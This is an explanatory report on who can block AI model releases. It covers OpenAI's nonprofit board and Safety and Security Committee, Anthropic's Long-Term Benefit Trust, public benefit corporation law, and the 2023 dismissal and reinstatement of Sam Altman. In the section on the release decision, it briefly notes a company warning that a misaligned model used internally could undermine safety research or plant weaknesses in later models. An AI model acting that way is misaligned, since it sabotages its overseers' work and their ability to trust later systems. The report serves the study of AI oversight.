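# Mission-Bound Trusts and Nonprofit Safety Committees as Authorities over AI Model Releases

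## Who decides whether an AI model is released, and what insulation from shareholders means

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sell artificial intelligence for profit, but both have given some control over their business to people who do not answer to shareholders. At OpenAI, these people are the directors of a nonprofit foundation, some of whom sit on its Safety and Security Committee. At Anthropic, they are the trustees of a Long-Term Benefit Trust. These groups are insulated bodies, meaning boards, committees or trusts whose members must serve a stated mission rather than shareholders' financial interests.

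The case for these trusts and committees starts from the size of the possible harm. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". If that is true, somebody has to be able to keep a dangerous model off the market even when selling it would be profitable. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asked "who actually gets to say no?" when money and mission conflict.

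### The release decision

After engineers train a new model, testers look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, and staff write a report on the risks. Managers read the report and decide whether to release the model. A board or one of its committees may review the decision, either beforehand or afterwards. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer normally make the final decision on whether the risk assessment and the resulting plan are adequate, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026).

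Managers can sell a model to everyone, offer it to selected customers, postpone it, or keep it inside the company. Anthropic's managers used several of these options in 2026. *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in April the company publicly judged a model, Claude Mythos, too risky for general release, which it had never done before. By August it had a seemingly stronger one, "Model 2", which it did not plan to release at all, according to *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026). On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Because managers can hold a model back on their own initiative, a withheld model does not prove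 that an insulated body acted.

Governments sometimes influence releases too. In June 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026).

A model can also do damage without being released. Companies use their models internally for months before selling them, or instead of selling them. Nolan noted that Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code and do some of its safety research, and that the company has warned that misaligned behaviour in internal use could undermine that work or plant weaknesses in later models. People whose authority covers only releases cannot control this internal use.

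### Why shareholders gain from an early release

The most obvious reason is revenue. Sharma imagines a company that has already promised customers a new model and reserved computing capacity for it. The safety team wants more tests, the sales team wants to launch, and the finance chief sees a shortfall for the quarter. During a delay, the company would keep paying for computing without earning income from the model. Sharma wants finance chiefs to calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before anyone approves a launch, to find out whether the company could afford to use its own safeguard.

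Competition makes delaying a release more damaging to a company. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) called this "not good growth" and attributed it largely to a period when customers found the company's models weaker than the competition. If 45% growth in a quarter can disappoint, a few months without a new model is a serious matter. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), wondered whether competition from permissive Chinese models would lead American companies to rethink their guardrails.

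Releasing an AI model early can create what economists call an externality, a cost that falls on outsiders. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), Vice Chancellor Laster of the Delaware court that hears company disputes gave the example of a factory that can choose between a cheap, dirty process and a costly, clean one. If the owners choose the dirty process, they keep all of the extra profit, and the neighbourhood bears most of the pollution. Similarly, an AI company's shareholders collect the revenue from an early release, and the most they can lose is what their shares are worth, while the victims of a catastrophe could be anyone. Insurance may not cover the victims' losses. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

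Big funds own a slice of the whole economy, so a disaster that enriched one company and hurt all the others would leave them poorer. The plaintiff in *McRitchie* made this argument against the directors of Meta, the owner of Facebook, where institutions held 75% of the publicly traded shares. Laster dismissed the suit, holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that one company, whatever else those investors own. Shareholders therefore cannot compel a company to be cautious for the sake of their other investments. Directors may still take wider interests into account, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) points out, because courts seldom second-guess business decisions.

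Delaying a release doesn't always hurt shareholders. A model that causes a scandal can make the share price fall sharply, and Nolan thought that Anthropic's restraint over Mythos might benefit the company in the long run. Companies are most tempted to release a model when the revenue is near and certain, and the harm is remote, improbable and would fall mostly on other people.

Investors also have the means to act on their preferences. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how venture capital firms in a typical start-up take board seats along with their shares, and how a board they control can hire and fire senior managers, set budgets and sell the company. When a start-up has to raise money on poor terms, the new investors may replace the whole board. A director who keeps voting to delay a release therefore knows they could lose their seat. Insulation means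 that shareholders neither choose nor dismiss the people who can block a release. It comes in degrees, because someone shareholders cannot dismiss may still own stock, draw a salary from the company or owe their seat to its founders.

### What directors and trustees owe, and to whom

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for a person or a purpose. Loyalty means putting that person or purpose ahead of one's own interest. Care includes finding out the relevant facts before deciding. The person or purpose the duty serves differs between an ordinary company, a public benefit corporation, a nonprofit and a trust.

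Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must seek to maximise its long-term value for the shareholders, and may look after customers or the public only as a means to that end. Vice Chancellor Cook restated this rule in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026). Directors still have plenty of discretion in daily business. For example, a director can defend a delayed launch by arguing that a disaster would ruin the company. They have less discretion when the company is up for sale, because they then have to seek the best price. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor, gave ABC News the example of Twitter, whose directors could hardly have refused Elon Musk's very high offer even if they had thought him the wrong owner for a public forum.

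A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the company's charter, under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*. Anthropic is a PBC, and so is the company that runs OpenAI's business. Anthropic's public benefit, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The statute does not specify how much weight each of the three should get, so directors could give safety a great deal of weight or rather little and still comply.

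Enforcement is weak and lies with shareholders. To sue over the balancing rule, plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the lesser of 2% or $2 million worth of shares. At the valuation of about $380 billion that Nolan gave for Anthropic in April 2026, a 2% stake would have cost around $7.6 billion, but $2 million in shares is enough for a listed company of that size. Members of the public may have other claims, such as for an injury, but they cannot sue under the rule because directors owe them no duty on account of the stated benefit or the company's effect on them.

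Plaintiffs who clear the threshold can still lose, because under the Delaware Code a director satisfies the duty if the decision was informed, disinterested and not one "that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock does not by itself make a PBC director "interested" in a decision about the balance, unless it would do so in an ordinary company. A director with a large shareholding could therefore weigh a launch against public safety and still be legally protected.

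*Drakes Landing*, decided in July 2026, gives an idea of how strong that protection is. MPower, a PBC that lends to foreign students, needed cash, and two of its lenders offered $20 million on terms that would raise their holding from about 25% of the stock to nearly 85%. They would convert old debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with the $15.50 investors had paid in 2021. Holders of more than half the stock objected and asked for a vote. A committee of three independent directors approved the deal without one. Owners of nearly 30% of the stock sued. Cook dismissed the case, partly because the plaintiffs challenged only the committee's search for a better price and alleged nothing about how it informed itself on the other two interests.

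The case concerned a financing, so we can only infer how it bears on model releases, but the statutory protection is the same. A PBC board has little to fear from shareholders who wanted the money if it delays a lucrative model, or from shareholders who cared about the mission if it releases a risky one after informing itself properly. The lawyers Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, advise boards to record in their minutes that they considered all three interests. Beyond lawsuits, the main check is a report to shareholders at least every two years on how the company has promoted its stated benefit. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is one such report, though the company intends to publish one every year and addresses it to the public.

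A nonprofit's directors owe their primary duty to its charitable mission and do not have to balance that mission against investors' returns. The state's attorney general can take action if they neglect this duty. *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025) recounts how critics of OpenAI's restructuring plan feared in 2025 that the duty would be lost. Frazier doubted that attorneys general have the resources to oversee such companies. Still, a nonprofit director who gives up revenue to keep a dangerous model off the market is fulfilling that duty. A director of a public benefit corporation is free to make the same choice, while a director of an ordinary corporation has to explain how it serves the shareholders.

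A trustee holds property under the terms of a trust document and must use it for whomever or whatever the document names. This is usually a person, such as a child who will inherit, but Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, which names a purpose instead. A purpose cannot sue a bad trustee as a person could, so someone else must have the right to enforce the trust.

### From being told to choosing the board

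A duty to a mission has little effect without the power to act on it. Suppose a company plans to release a new model on Monday. A body insulated from shareholders might hold any of the following powers, listed roughly from weakest to strongest.

1. To be told: managers send the trustees the test results on Friday, and the trustees can only read them.
2. To advise: the committee writes that the model needs another month of testing, and the chief executive thanks its members and releases it on Monday anyway.
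3. To delay: the committee orders two more weeks of tests, after which the managers may go ahead.
4. To halt one release: the committee orders the company to keep this model off the market, and the managers must obey until the committee lifts the order.
5. To appoint and remove directors: the trustees replace three of the five directors, and the new board dismisses the chief executive who wanted the launch.

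On paper, OpenAI's committee can halt model releases. Anthropic's trust mainly has the power to elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. Ranking the trust's power higher is reasonable if the measure is how much of the company each power affects, but that ranking doesn't account for how quickly each takes effect.

A body with the power to halt a launch can do so with one meeting and one order, but trustees whose power is to appoint directors need several steps. They must hear of the plan, agree that it is dangerous, find candidates willing to serve, and remove and replace directors under the charter's procedure. The new directors must then inform themselves before voting to stop the launch, since the law protects only informed decisions. They also owe their duty to the company and its three-way balance of interests, so the trustees cannot simply tell them how to vote. All this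 could easily take weeks, by which time the model may already have been released. A company can later withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot undo the uses people have already made of it. Once it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), it cannot withdraw the model at all.

The power to replace directors is slower than the power to halt a release, but it has advantages. A halt order covers one model, and the same managers can propose another two months later. A new board can replace the managers and change the safety budget and the rules for internal deployment. The prospect of removal may also make directors careful, although an outsider will find that effect hard to observe. Frazier suggested that without authority over directors, the people charged with upholding OpenAI's mission might have little ability to do so.

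### Five tests for an insulated body

The body first needs legal power, which should come from a charter, statute or binding agreement. The wording of that document determines which acts the power covers and what must happen before anyone can use it. A company policy that managers can rewrite is a much weaker basis.

Timely information matters almost as much, because a committee that learns of a danger after launch is too late to prevent it. The source of the information also matters, because managers who want the launch may describe the risks differently from the staff who ran the tests.

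Members also need enough expertise to understand a technical risk report and notice what is missing from it. Part-time members with no staff or advisers of their own will mostly have to rely on what the company tells them.

A body's independence depends on who chose its members, who pays them, whether they own shares, and whether they hold other posts at the company. A body insulated from shareholders can still depend on the founders or the chief executive.

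The last test is whether anyone can override the decision. Shareholders or founders may have a formal right to remove the members, amend their powers or reverse their decisions. An override can also be informal, as when staff and investors forced OpenAI's board to reinstate the chief executive it had dismissed in November 2023. Sharma proposes recording the name of whoever orders an override, and the reasons, before the release, so that a chief executive cannot release a model first and explain later.

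## OpenAI, November 2023: the board that dismissed its chief executive and was replaced

In 2023, OpenAI's board had about as much legal power over its company as an insulated body can have. On 17 November it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. By 22 November he had his job back, and most of the directors who had voted against him had left. Stokel-Walker concluded that the mechanisms for overseeing AI companies "may not be as powerful as they appear". How far that conclusion applies to stopping a dangerous model depends on which part of the board's power failed.

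### A nonprofit in charge of a company

Altman, Elon Musk and several others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, benefits all of humanity. By 2017 the founders believed they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk wanted control, but the others disagreed, and he left the board in 2018.

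OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019 as a "capped-profit" company. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their investment, and any profit beyond that was to go to the nonprofit. Frazier quotes the operating agreement, which gave the company's duty to the mission "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The nonprofit controlled the company, and because nobody owns a nonprofit, no shareholders could vote out its directors.

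OpenAI's directors had full legal control of the company, but it depended on Microsoft's computers. Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023 and got no vote on the board. In *Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate* (2023), Altman said that Microsoft had no board seat and did not control OpenAI, and that only the nonprofit would govern AGI technologies. He also said that Microsoft provided the capital and supercomputers OpenAI used to develop and test its models.

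In November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were independent directors who held no equity in OpenAI: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

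Several other directors had recently left in quick succession, leaving a board of six on which four votes were enough to remove Altman. The departures mattered because Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but thought it unfeasible while most of the board was friendly with Altman. He said this under oath on 1 October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*).

### What the directors knew about releases

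Sutskever gave his deposition for *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Musk accused Altman of abandoning OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The case went to trial in California in spring 2026, and former directors and executives testified about how the company had released its products.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner testified that the directors learned of it from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media*. She saw screenshots on Twitter. Robertson and Lopatto, reporting from the trial for The Verge, wrote that she wasn't surprised because she was used to the board not being well informed. Fan and Nguyen note that over a hundred million people signed up within two months. The board might have had the legal right to delay what was then the fastest-growing consumer product to date, but ChatGPT was already public when the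 directors found out.

Two further disputes concern the Deployment Safety Board, an internal body separate from the board of directors and responsible for reviewing new models before release. In 2022, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in a version of its Bing search engine in India. Two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, wrote in a letter to Altman that the Deployment Safety Board had not yet approved the model. Microsoft at first denied the test, then acknowledged it after a former OpenAI employee spoke out.

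TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the Indian test among the red flags that led the directors to dismiss Altman. Windows Central relayed a claim that Altman had kept news of the test to himself, and noted that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations. Whoever was at fault, the test shows that internal review offers little protection if a business partner can give users the model before the review.

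The other dispute is about GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers saw no need for a new model to go through the Deployment Safety Board. She checked with Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer. When asked in her testimony whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*.

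Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Sutskever's testimony does not establish that. He had accused Altman of lying to Murati about Kwon's opinion, but under questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, he admitted that he had never spoken to Kwon. He also did not know whether the model had gone through the Deployment Safety Board, or whether Altman had been for or against sending it there. Murati's testimony supports the claim that Altman misreported legal advice about a safety review, but it remains unclear whether OpenAI skipped the review.

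The misreporting alone would be serious for a board of directors. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that a nonprofit board could not accept a chief executive who skipped a safety review and lied about it, even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer was a paid witness for Musk and was assuming that Molo's version of events was true. But his reasoning holds for any company that relies on reviews, because a lucky outcome doesn't help directors judge the next model. Toner had made a broader complaint on a podcast in May 2024, alleging that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes "on multiple occasions" (Fortune, 2024).

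### From the vote to the reinstatement

In the autumn of 2023, Sutskever told the three independent directors about his concerns, and they asked him for evidence. He compiled a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of turning executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Murati. Sutskever sent the memo only to the independent directors, as a disappearing email, because he feared a leak. He did not show it to Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions about removing him, he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

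On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever, Toner, D'Angelo and McCauley signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive. Field reports this in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, which draws on trial exhibits.

The board announced its decision on Friday the 17th. OpenAI (2023) wrote on its website that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board in carrying out its responsibilities. The announcement gave no example. The directors also removed Brockman as chair of the board but wanted to keep him as president. He resigned within hours, according to Fortune (2023). According to Brockman, Murati was the only member of the management team who had known beforehand.

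On Saturday, sources told reporters that the board wanted Altman and Brockman back because investors and employees were pressing for it. Sutskever testified that on that day or the next, the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He didn't know which side had approached the other first. Anthropic's Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call with the board and were excited about the idea, but they raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended quickly. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal and recalled that the other directors were much more supportive.

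On Sunday the 19th the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch. It also published a second statement, saying that it stood by its decision and that Altman's "lack of transparency" had undermined its ability to supervise the company. Murati refused to sign a document that was apparently this statement. That night she and Altman exchanged 78 text messages in 14 hours. When he asked whether things were heading in a good or bad direction, she replied, "Directionally very bad." She hoped that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, could "help undo this". The texts also indicate that she had rehired Altman, and that D'Angelo knew.

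Microsoft announced on Monday that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory at the company. The same day, OpenAI's employees sent the board a letter threatening to resign and follow them unless it reinstated both men and then resigned. Microsoft had assured the employees that it had jobs for all of them. Almost everybody signed. Fan and Nguyen count nearly 670 signatures from 700 employees, and Field counts more than 750 within days, so the workforce must have been somewhat larger than 700. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever also signed, four days after he had signed the dismissal.

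Many of the signatories had money at stake. OpenAI's employees were about to sell some of their shares to outside investors, in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. The sale may not explain the whole revolt, since employees could want the money and also be loyal to their chief executive, but its timing made it harder for the board to keep its staff.

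Late on Tuesday the 21st, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return. D'Angelo stayed on the board. Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, joined as its chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined as a member. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats, though Altman rejoined the board later.

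### Trust, safety and the competing accounts

A special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. The firm found that it resulted from a breakdown in trust rather than a concern about AI safety.

The firm's client, a committee of Taylor and Summers, had some connection to the dispute. Both men owed their board seats to the settlement that brought Altman back, and the staff had asked for Taylor by name in their letter. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, testified that he knew of no reason to doubt either man's independence, but had been too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

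The witnesses' 2026 testimony is mostly consistent with the firm's finding. Toner attributed the dismissal to a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour, not to any single act. McCauley spoke of "buckets of concerns": Altman's resistance to oversight, his lies, and the worries of senior managers. Murati called her own criticism "completely management related". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that she described Altman telling one person one thing and another person the opposite. None of them claimed that the board dismissed Altman to prevent the imminent release of a catastrophically dangerous model.

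Distrust of the chief executive triggered the vote, but the dispute also had to do with safety. Some of the statements the directors distrusted were about safety reviews. McCauley testified that the nonprofit structure depended on managers keeping the board informed, and that she and her colleagues doubted they "could trust what the CEO was telling us" when the stakes for AI safety were about to get much higher. Part-time directors depend on the company's account of its tests, so if they stop believing the chief executive, they may reasonably want a new one before the next model is ready.

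Another explanation at the time came from a source quoted in the press, whom Fan and Nguyen cite. The source blamed a clash of cultures between Altman and Brockman, who favoured selling products, and Sutskever and his allies, who favoured the nonprofit mission. This explanation fits McCauley's worry about oversight of the for-profit arm better than it fits Murati's complaints about management.

The case for Altman is mainly a criticism of how the board handled his dismissal. Eddy set it out by questioning Sutskever about the memo. For one allegation after another, he conceded that he had relied on Murati and had not asked the people concerned. For instance, he had accused Altman of losing an earlier job for similar behaviour because Murati told him that somebody else had told her so. The memo suggested people the board might talk to, but Sutskever did not know whether it had talked to them.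 He testified that he hadn't changed his view of Altman but had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

Eddy also asked about Toner's links to Anthropic. In October 2023, Toner had published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board. Toner had also been associated with Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker once connected with Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei. Eddy was presumably suggesting that some directors preferred a competitor, but the evidence for that is thin. The merger talks began after the dismissal, when the directors urgently needed someone to run the company. Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for longer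 than anyone, and he did not want the merger.

Sutskever's testimony also calls for some caution, because he still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he gave it and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. These ties might have made him kinder to OpenAI, although he stood by the memo's central accusation as his view at the time.

### What *Musk v. Altman* decided

Musk had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years. He sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust by abandoning the founding mission and enriching themselves, and accusing Microsoft of helping them. He wanted the court to make OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, and dismantle the for-profit company. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had supported creating a for-profit arm, that his donations came with no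 conditions, and that he was trying to hurt a competitor of his own AI company, xAI.

The trial lasted three weeks. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee OpenAI created after the crisis, testified. On 18 May 2026, a nine-member advisory jury deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that Musk had filed too late, because he had known of the alleged breach more than three years before suing. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, including the claim against Microsoft. Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

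Because the case was resolved on timing, neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether the directors had been right about Altman. Altman's dismissal was a side issue anyway. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers used the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility.

The trial is valuable mainly for its evidence. Before it, the best public account of the directors' reasons was a podcast interview with Toner, who had an obvious interest in defending her vote. The trial added sworn accounts from three of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal and from the executive who had supplied much of the material. These witnesses agreed that Altman had been dishonest, which makes the board's complaint more credible. Their accounts also made the board look worse prepared than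 its reference to "a deliberative review process" had suggested. The testimony most changed the understanding of Murati's part. Staff had known her as the first name on the letter demanding Altman's return, but Toner testified that Murati's concerns had materially advanced the board's own.

### What the board controlled and what it did not

The board's legal power worked as written, although the episode can easily be read as showing that investors will get their way whatever legal rights a mission-bound board has. The directors dismissed Altman on the Friday, removed Brockman as chair, and appointed one interim chief executive and, two days later, another. Microsoft had $13 billion in the company but no vote that could reverse these decisions. Altman could return because the directors, as Sutskever testified, eventually agreed to resign and reinstate him.

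The directors agreed because they were losing the company. At a meeting during the crisis, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, which would be inconsistent with its mission. As Sutskever remembered it, Toner answered that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. She had a point in principle, since OpenAI's nonprofit existed to make AGI go well for humanity, not to preserve a company. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have continued similar work under Altman, outside the control of any nonprofit board, and the directors would have been left with legal control over very little.

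Microsoft made the staff's threat to resign believable. Employees who quit in protest normally have to find new jobs, and those who build large AI models also need enormous amounts of computing power. Microsoft could offer them both, along with the chief executive the board had dismissed. OpenAI's capped-profit structure had kept Microsoft off the board, but it did not stop an investor from hiring the company's staff.

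The directors also failed to explain the dismissal. They had 52 pages of allegations but published none of them. This was understandable, because most of the material came from Murati, and Sutskever had not checked it. But on Friday, employees who had admired Altman learned only that he had been less than candid about something. In the letter, they objected to the process as well as the result, and called the directors incompetent to oversee OpenAI. Sutskever had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way.

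Murati was best placed to persuade the staff. Toner testified that Murati "seemed totally uninterested" in telling her team about her own part in the decision, and that she would serve as interim chief executive only if the board could make the decision look legitimate. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner said, "and she didn't realize that she was the wind." The testimony shows how heavily the directors were relying on a successor whose support they had not secured.

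Better preparation would have helped the board, but it might not have been enough. The board could have checked the allegations, found a chief executive willing to defend the decision, spoken to Microsoft before the announcement and given the staff some examples. But the employees had a share sale to protect, and in their letter they rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast without considering safety. Even a detailed explanation based on safety reviews might have failed to persuade many of them.

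The nonprofit kept its legal control through the crisis, but the people exercising it changed. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, testified that the new directors did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as their predecessors. Staff and investors had therefore changed the character of an insulated body without changing its formal powers.

### Dismissing a chief executive and halting a model

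The directors were using their power to appoint and remove managers, so the crisis is only indirect evidence of what would have happened if they had tried to halt a model.

Halting a release would in some ways have been easier than dismissing the chief executive. If the board had ordered OpenAI to postpone GPT-4 Turbo for a month of further tests, employees would have kept their chief executive and, most likely, their share sale. Microsoft would have been annoyed, but it would have had no ousted leader to hire, and hardly any employees would have been ready to leave. The directors could have pointed to a missing review or a bad test result, which is easier to explain to engineers than a judgement about someone's character. They could also have lifted the order once the tests came back clean, whereas a dismissal is hard to make partial or temporary.

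Stopping a release would have been harder than dismissing Altman in one respect, because the directors could dismiss him at any time but could stop a release only if they heard of it in time. The ChatGPT launch and the Indian test of GPT-4 are therefore more relevant to a halt power than the five days in November. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee now has the power to halt releases, but it could not use that power to prevent a launch that its members learned of only afterward.

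The advantages of a halt also shrink as it gets longer. If the board had kept OpenAI's best model off the market for a year while competitors sold theirs, it would have put the value of employees' shares and Microsoft's investment at risk, and the staff could have made the same threat to leave. The managers would have had to carry out an order they disagreed with. If Altman had ignored it, the directors' last resort would have been to dismiss him.

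## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee: the powers it has on paper

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, six months after the board crisis. Four directors sat on it: Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Sam Altman, and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive. They had 90 days to review the company's safety practices and make recommendations to the full board. Because Altman was also the chief executive, the committee was hardly independent of the managers whose releases it might have to question.

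Altman left the committee in September 2024. O'Brien (2025) reports in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* that observers saw his departure as giving it more independence. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, took the fourth seat. OpenAI announced that managers would brief the committee on the safety tests of major models, and that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns.

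The committee's authority came from a resolution that all the nonprofit's directors signed on 15 September 2024, which OpenAI has not published. A board resolution is a weak basis for a power to halt releases, because the directors who pass one can normally repeal it. A year later, two state attorneys general made the committee part of an agreement that OpenAI cannot cancel on its own.

### Who controls OpenAI Group

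OpenAI's first restructuring plan, from December 2024, would have made the nonprofit a minority shareholder with no special control over the company. The nonprofit would have spent its money on health care, education and science. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had a say because they supervise charities, and OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters and charitable assets in California. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the two offices prompted OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in charge.

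OpenAI completed its revised restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the Foundation's stake at 26%, then worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft's at roughly 27%. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through a special class of shares, Class N, rather than through its 26% stake. While it keeps these shares, only the Foundation can appoint OpenAI Group's directors, however much stock other investors buy. It can also remove directors at any time. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell the business or weaken the Class N rights.

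Investors can help to remove a director, though. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a group of lawyers and a former OpenAI employee who had campaigned against the first plan, points to a clause in OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation that lets shareholders dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote. The other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The board had seven members after the restructuring, so they could remove at most two in that time.

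Such a vote would be hard to win against the Foundation's wishes. If every share carries one vote, investors would need about 90% of the shares the Foundation does not own, so Microsoft could block the attempt by abstaining. That percentage falls as the company sells new shares and dilutes the Foundation's stake. Not For Private Gain (2026) estimated that a $122 billion fundraising in March 2026 may have cut the stake to about 22%, and a stock market listing could cut it further. Even if investors removed a director they thought too cautious, the Foundation would choose the replacement.

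David Schizer, Musk's expert witness, pointed out at the 2026 trial that the rules for dismissing a chief executive who ignores a halt order had also changed. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), a simple majority of the nonprofit's board used to be enough, but the new bylaws require two-thirds of OpenAI Group's non-employee directors. With the boards of October 2025, the new threshold was only slightly higher, at four votes out of six instead of five out of eight. More importantly, Kolter lost his vote on the matter because he has no seat on OpenAI Group's board. The Foundation could still replace directors who refused to act, but that would take an extra step.

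### The clauses that touch releases

The restructuring agreements are a memorandum between OpenAI and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta (California Attorney General, 2025), and a statement of no objection from Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings. Both officials agreed not to oppose the restructuring in return for commitments that are largely the same in the two documents.

One of these commitments overrides the usual three-way balance of a public benefit corporation. On "safety and security issues", OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The rule is in the company's charter and covers the committee's decisions as well as the board's.

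Suppose a three-month delay would cost $5 billion in sales. A director of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh that loss against the danger, but a director of OpenAI Group may not count it as a reason to release the model. Managers could still argue that people need the product, or that humanity is better off if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful competitors. The rule allows these arguments because they are about the mission, and they often lead to the same conclusion as the financial ones.

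The committee must remain part of the nonprofit. The memorandum also obliges OpenAI Group and the Foundation to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. An approval right is stronger than a halt power in that the company must wait for the committee to agree before releasing a model, rather than being free to release it unless the committee intervenes in time. The contract presumably determines which releases need approval, but the public has not seen it.

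A separate clause of the memorandum lets the committee require measures to reduce a risk, up to and including "halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Managers therefore cannot defeat an order by showing that a model passed every test in the company's policy. Kolter described the power more mildly to O'Brien, as the ability to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", but the memorandum uses the word "require", and a court would interpret that word.

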